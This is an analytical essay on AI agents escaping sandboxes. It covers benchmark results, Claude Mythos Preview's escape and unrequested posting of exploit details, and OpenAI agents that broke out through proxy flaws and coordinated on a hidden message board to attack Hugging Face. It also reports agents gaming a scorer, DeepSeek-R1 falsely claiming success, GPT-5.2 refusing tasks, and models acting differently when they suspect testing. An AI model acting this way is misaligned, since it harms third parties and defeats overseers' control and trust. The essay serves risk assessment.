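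The length of a successful run varies more on some tasks than on others. On one of the excess-privilege tasks, the successful runs all used similar numbers of tokens, which suggests that a run needs a certain minimum length and that stopping early wastes it. On another task, successes came after very different amounts of work. Luck matters more on that task, and several short attempts may use the same budget better than one long one. Many runs cost around a dollar, so an attacker could afford to try both approaches.

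A 40-fold increase in budget amounts to 1.6 tenfold increases, enough to matter if the pattern continued that far. But budget alone doesn't explain Mythos Preview's results, because the other recent models had the same 100 million tokens and escaped in only 64% to 68% of runs. We can't tell from the published results how GPT-5 or Opus 4.5 would have done at level 5 with the larger budget. Opus 4.5 succeeded there twice with the smaller budget, which suggests that part of the apparent jump between model generations came from the test conditions.

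### Finding a weakness and using it

The hints that Marchand and colleagues gave GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 named the class of weakness or its CVE number. The experiment separates two things an agent has to do:

P(escape) = P(finds the weakness) × P(uses it | has found it)

A good hint raises the chance of finding the right weakness in time to nearly 1, so the remaining failures are mainly failures to turn that weakness into an escape. Hints doubled Opus 4.5's success on the harder tasks, which, taken literally, means that it found the right weakness in time only about half as often without a hint as with one. GPT-5 gained little from hints, which suggests that it mostly failed at turning a weakness into an escape.

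This reading is probably too simple. At budgets below 100,000 tokens, hints sped up both models considerably, so GPT-5 did spend effort on the search, though it didn't need the help with a larger budget. Marchand and colleagues suspect that GPT-5 learned useful things about the container by exploring without guidance, and that a hint made it narrow its search too soon. If so, the hint changed both factors, and the two effects may have partly offset each other.

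"Finding" a vulnerability here also meant recognizing a known one. All ten vulnerabilities were public, the newest since 2024, and the models had very likely read about them in training. The agent had to inspect the container, work out which documented weaknesses it might have, and recall how they work. That skill is useful to an attacker, but it differs from searching unfamiliar code for a flaw that nobody has described. The hint experiment therefore can't be used to estimate how much harder a breach becomes when the vulnerability is new.

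### Failures that were not about skill

GPT-5.2 escaped in 27% of runs and the older GPT-5 in about half. At level 3, GPT-5 succeeded in 41% of runs and GPT-5.2 in none. Marchand and colleagues suggest that changes in training may have weakened the newer model's ability to act as an agent, though they can't check this without knowing how OpenAI trained it.

GPT-5.2's transcripts point at least as strongly to unwillingness. The model refused three of the 18 tasks within its first five messages and gave up early in 92% of its failures. That percentage comes from a single run of each task and evidently represents 12 of 13 failures, but a wider search found messages worded like refusals in about 46% of all GPT-5.2's runs and almost none of Opus 4.5's. Marchand and colleagues read a sample of such messages from all the models and found that most were real refusals, such as declining to go further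 without formal authorisation. GPT-5.2 could also sustain long attempts, since more than a tenth of its successful runs were over 100 messages long.

None of this proves that GPT-5.2 was as skilled as GPT-5. A model may give up because it objects to the task or because it has run out of ideas, and some of the GPT models' messages described the task as unsolvable or beyond them. Still, GPT-5.2 probably scored lower because it tried less, despite the instruction to escape. If the two scores measured only capability, they would mean that OpenAI's models had become much worse at escaping from one version to the next, which is less likely. Anthropic has since built a test that measures propensity directly. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes giving models routine tasks in weakened sandboxes and recording whether they reach outside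 unasked.

In 70% of the failed runs that the team examined, DeepSeek-R1 wrongly claimed to have succeeded. It submitted an average of 12 incorrect flags per run, while Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 never submitted an incorrect flag. DeepSeek-R1's low overall score of 16% probably does reflect low ability, including a poor ability to tell whether an attack has worked.

### The ratings as a forecasting tool

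The levels work fairly well for comparing models at a given moment. The ratio of two models' success rates at a level is a likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly an escape at that level suggests that one model was responsible rather than the other. An escape at level 1 favours Opus 4.5 over Haiku 4.5 by only 1.5 to 1, and an escape at level 2 by 2.5 to 1. At level 3 the ratio is at least 4 to 1, even if Haiku's true success rate is 10%, the top of its confidence interval.

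The levels that help distinguish models change as models improve. The ratio between Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview is exactly 1 at levels 1 and 2, because both models always succeed. It is about 2 at level 3 and about 6 at level 5, though the difference in budgets inflates both figures. An escape that would have indicated a leading model when Marchand and colleagues began testing could soon have come from many models, so a rating needs a date to serve as evidence of unusual ability.

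The tasks' difficulty ratings only loosely matched the order in which models solved them. Only one task, which involves a kernel flaw from 2017, got the top score from all three experts. Opus 4.5 solved it in two runs out of five, Opus 4.6 in four, and GPT-5.4-Pro and GPT-5.5 in all five. Yet Opus 4.6 and the two GPT models never solved a different kernel task, which two experts had rated level 3 and the third level 4. The flaw in that task is a race condition, so the attacker has to make two operations collide at the right moment. In *ExploitGym*, Wang and colleagues had named this kind of timing as one reason why kernel exploits are hard for models. The time an expert would need doesn't reflect this difficulty well, because a professional can start from a published exploit that already gets the timing right.

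The ratings were a worse guide to when models would solve the tasks. UK AISI wrote in March 2026 that no model had solved the hardest tasks, and within months one model had solved them all. A forecaster who also took the rate of progress into account would still have had trouble. Marchand and colleagues cite an estimate that the length of task AI can complete doubles about every seven months. Going from half-hour tasks to two-hour tasks takes two doublings, which would have put reliable success at level 5 about 14 months away.

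Some of the surprise came from the delay in publication. GPT-5 was already about seven months old when its results came out, so the models had been improving for longer than the dates of the papers suggest. The budget had also grown 40-fold. Levels 4 and 5 contain only five containers between them, and a model that learned to adapt published exploits a little more reliably could be expected to escape from several of them at once. These are good reasons not to use the episode to measure how fast capability grew, and not to use a task's rating in human time to predict when models will complete it. A forecaster would also need to know where models are on that scale, how fast they are improving and how much computation they will have, and in this case all three estimates would have been out of date.

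The benchmark can measure little further improvement, because a newer model could beat Mythos Preview only by crashing fewer sandboxes. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 are the latest models with published scores. UK AISI has kept a set of tasks private, which should help if later models have seen the public ones in training, but it has not released scores on them.

Marchand and colleagues wrote in the first version of the paper that properly configured, up-to-date containers "remain appropriate isolation for current models", since no model had found a new vulnerability. That was weak support, because every container in the benchmark had an easier way out, so an agent had no reason to look for a new vulnerability. By August, GPT-5.6-Cyber was finding new flaws in up-to-date virtualisation software, which is normally a stronger barrier than a container. Trail of Bits then tried the same model against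 Firecracker, a virtual machine with very few features and so less code to attack. The model crashed the host through kernel flaws that the developers had already fixed, but did not get out. The tester thought it might have done so with more time.

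## Claude Mythos: an escape on request, and breach rates that fell

Claude Mythos Preview, the only model to have solved every task in SandboxEscapeBench, had also escaped from a sandbox at Anthropic. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model on 7 April, describes that escape. Largely because of the model's hacking skills, Anthropic released it only to selected partners, who would use it to find and fix flaws in important software.

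During a behavioural test, an early internal version of the model had access to a secured sandbox computer. A simulated user told it to try to escape and to message the researcher running the test. The computer was supposed to reach only a few predetermined services, but the model gained broad internet access with what Anthropic called a "moderately sophisticated multi-step exploit". The researcher found out from an unexpected email. Without being asked, the model had also posted details of its exploit on several public but hard-to-find websites.

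According to a footnote in the card, the "escape" widened what the sandbox computer could reach but did not move the model. The model ran on a separate system, which also held its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and sent commands to the sandbox computer. Anthropic adds that the model did not show it could access its own weights, which it would need in order to run independently, or any of the company's internal systems. The user hadn't asked for either, so the test gives no reason to think the model had reached its limit.

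### Requested and unrequested actions

The simulated user ordered the escape, so it is evidence of what the model can do but little evidence of what it tends to do. The posting was the model's own idea, so it is better evidence of the model's tendencies. It required no skill beyond what the model had already shown, because anyone with an internet connection can put text on a website.

The distinction between the two is slightly unclear. Anthropic lists the broad internet access among "additional, more concerning actions" that followed the escape, but the model needed some connection to send the message it was told to send. If a narrower connection would have been enough, taking the broader one was also partly the model's choice.

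Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, give the escape as their first example of "reckless, deceptive, and unauthorized actions", although the user had ordered it. Other incidents in the system card better support their argument that policymakers should worry about what the model does on its own as well as about misuse. Without being asked, earlier versions of the model looked for credentials while doing ordinary work, and in several cases they got into resources that Anthropic had deliberately withheld. Occasionally they did so after the software around them had warned them not to work around an obstacle. Anthropic is fairly confident that these versions were trying to finish their assigned tasks and had no hidden goal. It has not seen the final version do anything as severe.

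Rates from training are more informative than any of these anecdotes, because a single escape on request can't show how often the model tries to escape or how often its attempts succeed. According to *Section 4a*, an online summary of the card's alignment chapter, the model tried to get around network restrictions in about 0.05% of training episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%. If every success also counts as an attempt, roughly one attempt in five worked. The 0.05% figure mostly measures propensity, and the one-in-five success rate measures capability against the restrictions in those episodes.

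### Grading an escape by an undisclosed method

The escape is hard to grade as evidence of capability. Anthropic has not published which flaws the model used, whether anyone already knew of them, how many times testers had made the same request, or how well they had secured the sandbox. It had reason to withhold the flaws because other people could use them, but that reason doesn't apply to the number of attempts. "Secured" and "moderately sophisticated" are the company's own judgements, and it gives no scale for them.

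The exploit may have used a series of misconfigurations, such as a permitted service that forwarded requests to places it shouldn't. If so, the minimum ability required would be modest. GPT-5, a model from 2025, solved all eight misconfigurations in SandboxEscapeBench, although combining several is harder than using one.

If the breach used known vulnerabilities, the minimum capability it shows would be higher, by an amount that depends on how much help was already public. GPT-5 solved only one of the benchmark's ten known vulnerabilities, all of which had public exploits. Even without an exploit to copy, an attacker can get help from the software maker's patch, which *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) calls "a roadmap to the bug".

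If even one of the flaws was new, the model had to discover it in a system its testers had set up to contain the model. The escape would then be in the same class as the one OpenAI reported in July, and would have happened at least three months earlier.

Tests by outside partners make the first two possibilities more likely. The partners found an early version of Mythos Preview highly capable of escaping through known vulnerabilities or misconfigurations. In a harder test, with a properly configured and fully patched sandbox, it found no new exploit. That result isn't conclusive, because the test used a different sandbox and the model's results were still improving when it reached the token limit.

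An observer who doesn't know how the agent escaped can still estimate how much the escape shows about its capability. The table extends the earlier invented example of a strong and a weak agent by adding a known vulnerability, which the strong agent exploits in 70% of runs and the weak one in 20%. In this example, the sandbox is equally likely to be any of the three kinds. The observer starts with a 20% belief that the agent is strong, and the last column gives that belief after the observer sees it escape.

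| Easiest way out | Strong agent escapes | Weak agent escapes | Likelihood ratio | Belief after the escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misconfiguration | 90% | 80% | 1.1 | 22% |
| Known vulnerability | 70% | 20% | 3.5 | 47% |
| New vulnerability | 50% | 2% | 25 | 86% |
| Undisclosed | 70% | 34% | 2.1 | 34% |

The observer has to average the chances of escape before dividing, which gives a ratio of about 2. Averaging the three ratios instead would wrongly give about 10. Weak agents do sometimes escape, nearly always from badly configured sandboxes, and an escape by an undisclosed method could be one of those.

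The escape is also evidence about the sandbox. Before the escape, each of the three kinds of sandbox had a probability of one in three. Afterwards, the probability is about 66% that the sandbox was misconfigured and about 9% that the only way out was a new vulnerability. So when a company reports an escape without saying how the model got out, readers have at least as much reason to doubt the sandbox as to be impressed by the model.

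These numbers are illustrative. In the real case, the phrase "multi-step exploit" is evidence against a single open path, which should raise the ratio, but an unknown number of earlier attempts should lower it. Without more information from Anthropic, neither adjustment would bring the ratio close to 25.

### Results on real software

Much stronger evidence of the model's capability came out on the same day as the card. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported what happened when Anthropic's researchers told the model to find and exploit flaws in real software.

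One target was OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. The model found a 27-year-old flaw in its networking code that would let an attacker crash any machine that answered a connection. Artificial Intelligence Pulse (2026), summarising the results, reports that about 1,000 runs cost under $20,000 in total, or less than $20 each, and also produced dozens of other findings. Nobody could have known beforehand which run would find the flaw, so the fair way to calculate its cost is to divide the total among everything the runs found, rather than count only the successful run.

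A second experiment tested exploit writing. Claude Opus 4.6 had earlier found a set of crashes in Firefox 147 but had turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic made this into a standard test with 50 categories of crash and five trials for each. The model had to choose a promising crash and develop it into an exploit that ran the model's own code, in a version of Firefox's JavaScript engine without the browser's usual outer defences. Live in the Future counts 181 working exploits by Mythos Preview and partial control in 29 more trials. Out of 250 trials, 181 working exploits would be a success rate of 72%.

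Almost all of the 181 exploits relied on the same two bugs, which the model repeatedly picked out from different starting points. When the researchers removed those two, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models, and it exploited four distinct bugs in total, against one for Opus 4.6. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a weaker model, improved when the two bugs were removed. After reading a few transcripts, Anthropic guessed that Sonnet had identified them as the most promising but couldn't finish the exploits, and that without them it explored the rest more thoroughly. A model can thus fail because it chose a target that was too hard when an easier one was available, which is one more reason not to treat a failure as the limit of its capability.

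Live in the Future reports that in a broader search of roughly 7,000 entry points in open-source programs, Mythos Preview took complete control of a program in ten cases, while earlier models each did so at most once. Anthropic says several weeks of such work found thousands of new vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

The Firefox test has a known number of trials and earlier models to compare with, and the OpenBSD search has a known budget, while the sandbox escape has none of these. Outsiders will also be able to check many of the findings. In April, developers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of them, so Anthropic couldn't safely publish the details. Instead, it published cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints computed from the documents that describe the flaws. Anthropic has committed to releasing each document once the flaw is fixed, and anyone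 can then recompute the fingerprint to confirm that the company had the finding in April. It made no such commitment about the method of the escape.

In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic wrote that the model's ability to find complex vulnerabilities concerned them less than its ability to turn vulnerabilities into building blocks and combine those into complete attacks. A hard escape would need that second ability.

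The model found thousands of new vulnerabilities in real software but none in the outside testers' patched sandbox. The two tasks are very different. A researcher searching all important software can count a flaw anywhere as a success and can pay for thousands of runs, while an agent in a sandbox has to find a flaw in the few programs that confine it, within its own budget. The results on real software therefore make it plausible that this model could escape through a new vulnerability, but they don't show how likely that is in any given sandbox.

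### Fewer breaches from more skilled models

Later Claude models were better at finding vulnerabilities and much less likely to leave a sandbox unasked. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a test in which Anthropic placed its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and recorded how often they used credentials or files from outside it. Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3%, and Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, in 3.1%.

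The sandbox was weak by design, so any of these models could presumably get out if it tried, and the rates should mostly reflect how often the models try. Mythos 5's high rate was not limited to this test. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs when the UK AI Security Institute tested it with a live internet connection.

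There is no sign that Mythos 5.2 breaches less because it is less able. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1, the version in between, matched or exceeded Mythos 5 on its cybersecurity tests. A Mozilla engineer quoted by Pogorelec said that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's results in searches for Firefox vulnerabilities, even though each earlier round had left fewer and subtler bugs to find. Anthropic also tested how many of 1,829 already public flaws its models could find again. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of them, while Opus 5.5, running without its safeguards, found 81.3%. The models' training data may have included some of the published vulnerabilities, so the Mozilla result is better evidence. METR (2026), which tested AI research ability, not hacking, also judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above the previous version on tasks with checkable answers.

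Mythos 5 is a weaker hacker than Mythos 5.2, but it breached the weakened sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. Treating breaches as a sign of capability would therefore rank the two models in the wrong order. If we knew only that one of them had breached the sandbox in one scenario, the likelihood ratio would favour Mythos 5 by nearly 13 to 1. Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 have almost the same breach rate, although one of them misses nearly twice as many vulnerabilities as the other. It would take around 60,000 scenarios per model to distinguish their rates of 3.1% and 3.3% with any confidence.

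Breach rates fell steeply across models released during 2026, but the danger from AI hacking did not necessarily recede. Anthropic had given a similar warning in April, when it called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far but probably also the one with the greatest alignment-related risk. It compared the model to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes clients on more dangerous climbs. Verma and Tkeshelashvili dislike the comparison because it suggests that people choose the risk, whereas they think we are more like passengers on a plane. Under either comparison, expected harm goes up if breaches become 12 times rarer but each one can do 20 times as much harm.

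### Suspicion of being tested

The 3.1% may also underestimate Mythos 5.2's rate outside tests. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic found the model said it suspected a test more often than other recent Claude models did, and that the company acknowledges this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. The earlier Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main set of behavioural tests, and Verma and Tkeshelashvili point out that this happened most in the scenarios relevant to loss of control.

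We can work out how much suspicion would be needed to explain the whole drop. Suppose that Mythos 5.2 never leaves the sandbox when it suspects a test, and otherwise leaves it at some underlying rate:

observed rate = (1 − share of scenarios with suspicion) × underlying rate

If the model suspected a test in 29% of scenarios and held back in all of them, an observed rate of 3.1% would imply an underlying rate of 4.4%, still far below 39%. The underlying rate would reach 39%, the rate observed in Mythos 5, only if the model suspected a test and held back in 92% of scenarios. That is a very large share, but it can't be ruled out for a model so inclined to suspect tests.

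The formula also assumes that suspicion makes a model more careful, but it sometimes makes a model less careful. Mythos 5 uploaded its malicious package to a public registry after persuading itself that the internet was simulated. A model that says it suspects "a test" could mean that someone is judging its conduct or that its targets are fake. The first belief may make it behave better, while the second may make it more likely to attack.

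Critics had raised a more general version of this worry when Mythos Preview came out. In comments collected in Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos*, Yudkowsky compared the model to a very clever candidate for the imperial Chinese civil service, who would write excellent essays on Confucian ethics whatever he believed. "Predicting what the examiner wants to see is a capabilities problem," he wrote. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, complained that Anthropic had trained away warning signs and then called the result alignment. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, replied that the card had been fairly open about how inadequate present methods would be for superintelligence, but he rejected the view that current alignment is meaningless.

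If Yudkowsky is right, the breach rate could have fallen partly because a more capable model is better at working out what its testers want. If Thomas is right, more of the fall reflects a real change in how the model behaves, but on either view Mythos 5.2 is still able to escape.

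## The OpenAI agents of July 2026

OpenAI has described in detail how its agents got out of their sandbox in July 2026, which Anthropic never did for Mythos Preview. OpenAI published a statement on 21 July, gave a talk at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August, and then released a technical report with events timed to the minute. These accounts are detailed enough to grade each step of the breach by difficulty, which varied widely. Some steps required a previously unknown flaw, while others required only a login that someone had left in public view.

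The agents were attempting tasks from *ExploitGym*. They got onto the internet through OpenAI's package proxy, a copy of JFrog's product Artifactory. They then guessed that Hugging Face might hold material about the tests, and broke into its systems between 11 and 13 July. According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained administrator-level access to one of its clusters and downloaded four private code repositories.

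### The links and their grades

The table follows the dates in OpenAI's technical report and grades each link by what was public at the time.

| Date (2026) | What the agents used | Whose system | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 12 May | The shared login for fetching packages, which also let them leave notes | OpenAI | Misconfiguration (feature misuse) |
| 26 May | A request-forgery flaw in the proxy, which gave indirect internet access | OpenAI | Vulnerability, unclear whether new |
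| 26 June | A flaw in how the proxy renewed logins, which gave administrator rights | OpenAI | New vulnerability |
| 8–9 July | A separate flaw in the proxy, which opened the internet again | OpenAI | New vulnerability |
| 9 July | A flaw in how the proxy stored container images | OpenAI | New vulnerability |
| 10 July | 14 users' login tokens, exposed in a public dataset | Hugging Face | Misconfiguration |
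| 11–13 July | Flaws in the software that processes uploaded datasets, then credentials with broad privileges | Hugging Face | New vulnerabilities of familiar kinds, then misconfiguration |
| 13 July | A flaw in how the proxy unpacked data, which gave administrator rights | OpenAI | New vulnerability |
| 19 July | A published kernel flaw, with a public exploit adapted to the machine | OpenAI | Known vulnerability |

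The nine rows are not all steps in one attack. The agents reached Hugging Face through the proxy flaw of 8–9 July, the exposed tokens and the flaws in Hugging Face's own software. They also used a test application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the internet without a login. The breaches of May and June came before OpenAI rebuilt the proxy on 6 July. OpenAI says that the agents' attacks on its own infrastructure, including the kernel exploit, contributed nothing to the Hugging Face break-in.

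Some of the grades are uncertain. OpenAI calls the later proxy flaws novel or previously unknown, but it doesn't say this of the May flaw, which allowed request forgery (getting a server to send requests to places the attacker can't reach). JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) confirms that OpenAI's models found several flaws unknown to JFrog that could give internet access, but it doesn't date them, so it's unclear whether they include the May flaw. On 9 July two agents also took full control of the virtual machine that hosted their sandbox. OpenAI doesn't explain how, so that step can't be graded.

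The flaws at Hugging Face were new only in that the company presumably hadn't known about them. They let an attacker read files or inject code, which are problems a security tester would look for in a service that opens files uploaded by strangers. They resemble the SQL injection in the Claude incidents, though the OpenAI agents had to do much more with what they found.

That leaves four flaws in the proxy that OpenAI describes as new, and its agents used all four within 18 days. Willison (2026) noted in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* that JFrog's release notes credit OpenAI with eight CVEs. But OpenAI also reported flaws that its models found when asked to look for them during the review after the incident, so the eight can't be used as a count of what the escaping agents found.

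### The proxy after the repair

The Trail of Bits experiment was informative because the tester closed each route and watched whether the model found another. OpenAI unintentionally did something similar when it responded to an outage on 4 July, which the agents' activity had caused by overloading the proxy. Investigators found that someone had gained administrator rights. They took the proxy offline, removed the shared login from new workloads, blocked the flawed functions and brought a rebuilt proxy online early on 6 July. Later that day, three attempts to reach outside addresses failed.

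Less than 47 hours after the rebuild, agents were on the internet again. They also recreated the message board they had lost, "through a completely different mechanism", according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face*. The agents could have found one new vulnerability by luck, but luck is a much weaker explanation for their finding another soon after the operator had fixed the previous one.

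However, the model had already had weeks of practice, some of it on the product it later broke. OpenAI says that the agents that set up the second message board had been trained while the first board and the earlier internet access still existed. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates the start of that training run to 11 June. OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded the model for probing infrastructure it wasn't supposed to touch, and that such probing became more common as training went on. Finding a flaw after weeks with a product shows less general skill than finding one in an afternoon with unfamiliar software.

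Outsiders also don't know how hard these flaws were to find. A product in which four new vulnerabilities were found in 18 days may have had many that were easy to find. Nobody has published an estimate of how long a professional would need to find these flaws, though such estimates exist for the SandboxEscapeBench tasks.

### Tens of thousands of agents

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the best account of the scale of the incident. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' messages and transcripts. They report that OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents in the experiments that began on 7 July. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board by 13 July, and about 700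 of these agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. OpenAI describes the research model as similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol and trained for persistence and for collaboration between agents, among other things. Agents running on that model carried out the main sequence of break-ins at Hugging Face. Both models ran with reduced safeguards.

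Most of the agents that turned to the board seem to have had tasks they couldn't solve. *ExploitGym* has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model has ever solved. Some of these are probably impossible. Of the tasks that came up on the board, 93% were among these 198, so an unsolved task was nearly 50 times as likely to come up as a solved one. As in the Claude incidents, the trouble started mainly when agents got stuck on the intended work.

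METR found that most of the agents went to Hugging Face hoping to find information about an automated scorer, which they believed would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had first said that they went there to steal the answers. But within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how the test generated its flags, so they could already produce a correct answer for any task. As METR understands it, OpenAI hadn't set up any check of the kind they feared, so they could have submitted the flags and received full marks.

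The agents therefore didn't need the break-in even to cheat. Hundreds of them spent days on a problem that didn't exist because they assumed a description in the benchmark's published paper applied to OpenAI's version of the test. This hardly counts against their hacking skill, but it is a reason to doubt that they were collectively brilliant.

The amount of computation the attack used is not public. A figure of 3 million GPU hours has circulated, which JFrog says is how long the chain of events took "to materialize". *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI spent those hours investigating the incident. Forlini is right, because she quotes OpenAI's Eric Wallace telling the Black Hat audience that the company had been running AI models over billions of logs and "spending millions and millions of GPU hours to look into this problem". Experts told Forlini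 that this much computing is worth between $4 million and $15 million. A forecaster who followed JFrog would take that as the cost of an AI escape through new vulnerabilities, when the real cost could be far lower.

### The arithmetic of many tries

With this many agents, a breach can be likely even if each agent is very unlikely to manage one. Suppose that 1,200 agents work separately and each has a 0.1% chance of finding a way out. Then:

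P(at least one gets out) = 1 − (1 − 0.001)^1200 ≈ 70%

Any one of these agents would fail 999 times in 1,000, yet the company running them should expect a breach.

The right number of tries may not be 1,200, which counts the agents that used the board. Most of them had already started probing the proxy, so they are roughly the right group for measuring what the model can do when it tries, though some agents may have tried and never found the board. An estimate of how often a company should expect a breach when it runs such a test should count every agent launched. With 20,000 agents, a 0.006% chance per agent would make a breach 70% likely.

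More tries also make a breach weaker evidence about the model, as they did for the invented agents with 100 runs each. Suppose each agent has a 0.1% chance of getting out if the model is strong and a 0.01% chance if it is weak. A breach by a single agent on its only try then favours the strong model by 10 to 1. The table shows the likelihood ratios when an observer learns only that at least one agent got out.

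| Independent agents | Strong model breaches | Weak model breaches | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.01% | 10 |
| 1,200 | 70% | 11% | 6.2 |
| 20,000 | nearly 100% | 86% | 1.2 |

The OpenAI agents found four new flaws in one product, and a second way out of the sandbox soon after the repair. This is some evidence of capability, because a weak model with many tries might well find one flaw but would be less likely to find several in quick succession.

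### How sharing changes the calculation

The calculation treats each agent as a separate try, but OpenAI's agents told each other what they found. According to IANS's *Black Hat* (2026), Wallace said in the Black Hat talk that a model that gets through "can leave the door open for other agents". In the attack on Hugging Face, for example, one agent found a flaw early on 11 July that let it read files from the company's servers. A second agent reproduced the attack and posted the method, and hundreds of agents then stopped what they were doing and joined in.

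So the 700 attackers do not amount to 700 independent successes. One agent discovered the flaw. For the agents that later read about it on the board, it was in effect a known vulnerability with a working exploit, even though the public and Hugging Face still knew nothing about it.

On 19 July, agents running on a different internal OpenAI model found a stolen signing key, and the tools for using it, among files that earlier agents had left in the proxy. They used these to make themselves administrators. Someone who saw only that model's transcript might credit it with a serious compromise, even though another model had already done most of the hard work.

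Sharing findings can make a breach far more likely than the simple formula suggests, because the agents can divide the steps among themselves. Suppose an escape takes three steps and each agent has a 1% chance of working out any given step. A lone agent completes all three one time in a million, so the chance that any of 1,200 agents working separately escapes is only about 0.12%. If all 1,200 try each step and share what they find, the group needs only one success per step and is practically certain to escape, even though no agent has become better at hacking.

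But the agents were also copies of very few models, which reduces the advantage of having so many. If one copy overlooks a flaw because of something its training left out, the others will probably overlook it too. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model can find a certain flaw at all, and that if it can, each agent has a 1% chance of finding it. The average chance per agent is still 0.1%, but the chance that at least one of 1,200 agents succeeds is 10%, compared with 70% if their chances were independent. Sharing can make this worse by leading all the agents to try the same idea. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack on Hugging Face began, and more than 90% of them soon joined it.

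The 70% is therefore neither a maximum nor a minimum, and there is too little data to replace it with a better figure. The nearest thing to a repetition came on 9 July, when, according to OpenAI, a second agent took control of its host virtual machine independently of the first. Two successes among 1,200 agents would be a rate of about 0.17%, but OpenAI doesn't say how many agents tried that step, and it may not have listed every success.

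### The case for a change in capability

Many people who studied the incident concluded that AI hacking had reached a new level. OpenAI called the incident unprecedented, and its security engineer Michael Dalton called it a "watershed moment" at Black Hat. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI cybersecurity at Meta, said in Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* that the incident would look in retrospect like "an inflection point in AI safety". Willison, who had no stake in the matter, thought the attack was very sophisticated.

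The new vulnerabilities are the first evidence for this view. Artifactory is a commercial product that many companies depend on, and its maker confirmed that it had not known about the flaws. OpenAI wrote that its models had shown they could find new ways into real systems without access to the source code. This is considerably harder than working with the code, because a researcher who can't read it has to guess at the program's behaviour from outside.

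The agents also had to combine several steps. They needed the proxy to reach the internet, the internet to find the exposed tokens, the tokens to upload files to Hugging Face, and the flaws in its file processing to get into its systems. Once inside, they went from running code on one server to controlling parts of several clusters in under 13 hours. Nobody had designed this route, and the agents had no assurance that it would work, whereas the designer of a capture-the-flag challenge has usually made sure that it has a solution.

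According to METR, the task instructions made clear that an agent should use only the vulnerability it had been given. But the agents picked their own target, divided up the work and kept going for days. A human team would need a good deal of planning and management to do the same. OpenAI believes this was the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking someone without authorisation.

Evidence from other organizations has weakened the suspicion that OpenAI was exaggerating. In July, SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* sensibly advised readers to treat the story as marketing until someone corroborated it. Since then, JFrog has confirmed the flaws and METR has read the agents' reasoning about the attack. Hugging Face had also detected and disclosed the intrusion before it knew that OpenAI was behind it.

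### The case for weak defences

Other experts thought the same attack mostly showed bad security. The computer scientist Cal Newport argued that it was unsurprising, because OpenAI had given a hacking system a hacking test, *ExploitGym*, with the usual restraints removed. He thought the important point was OpenAI's sloppiness in its race with Anthropic.

The agent used request forgery, code injection and stolen credentials, which have been part of every penetration tester's training for years. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, told Scientific American that the agent had not invented a wholly new method. SANS Internet Storm Center also called the techniques "mundane", but said the autonomy was not. It saw AI as making attacks faster and cheaper without changing what an attack is.

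The attack was also noisy. The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind* reports that it involved 17,600 actions over four and a half days, and that most of them failed. Kyle Ryan of the security start-up Pensar was impressed by the endurance but called the incident "more of a defensive failure than exceptionally good offense". Hugging Face's monitoring had flagged the activity as an attack, but the alert wasn't urgent enough to page anyone in time. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) lists faster paging among the company's improvements since then.

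Hugging Face was an easier target than most companies of its size. *The first known runaway AI agent* (Willison, 2026) quotes the commentator Martin Alderson's point that the company's business is running models and code uploaded by strangers, which gives an attacker an enormous number of places to try. One stolen credential then gave the agents high privileges on several systems at once. Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University said the agents' use of outside accounts "wasn't so much a breach as the front door was left open".

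OpenAI's own defences may have been worse. An internal team noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access around 26 May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, which responders traced to an *ExploitGym* run that was using the proxy as a message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. After the outage in July, OpenAI rebuilt the proxy and restarted its cybersecurity tests a day later. Before most of this was public, Stephen Casper of Harvard described the system as "not particularly well sandboxed and not particularly well monitored".

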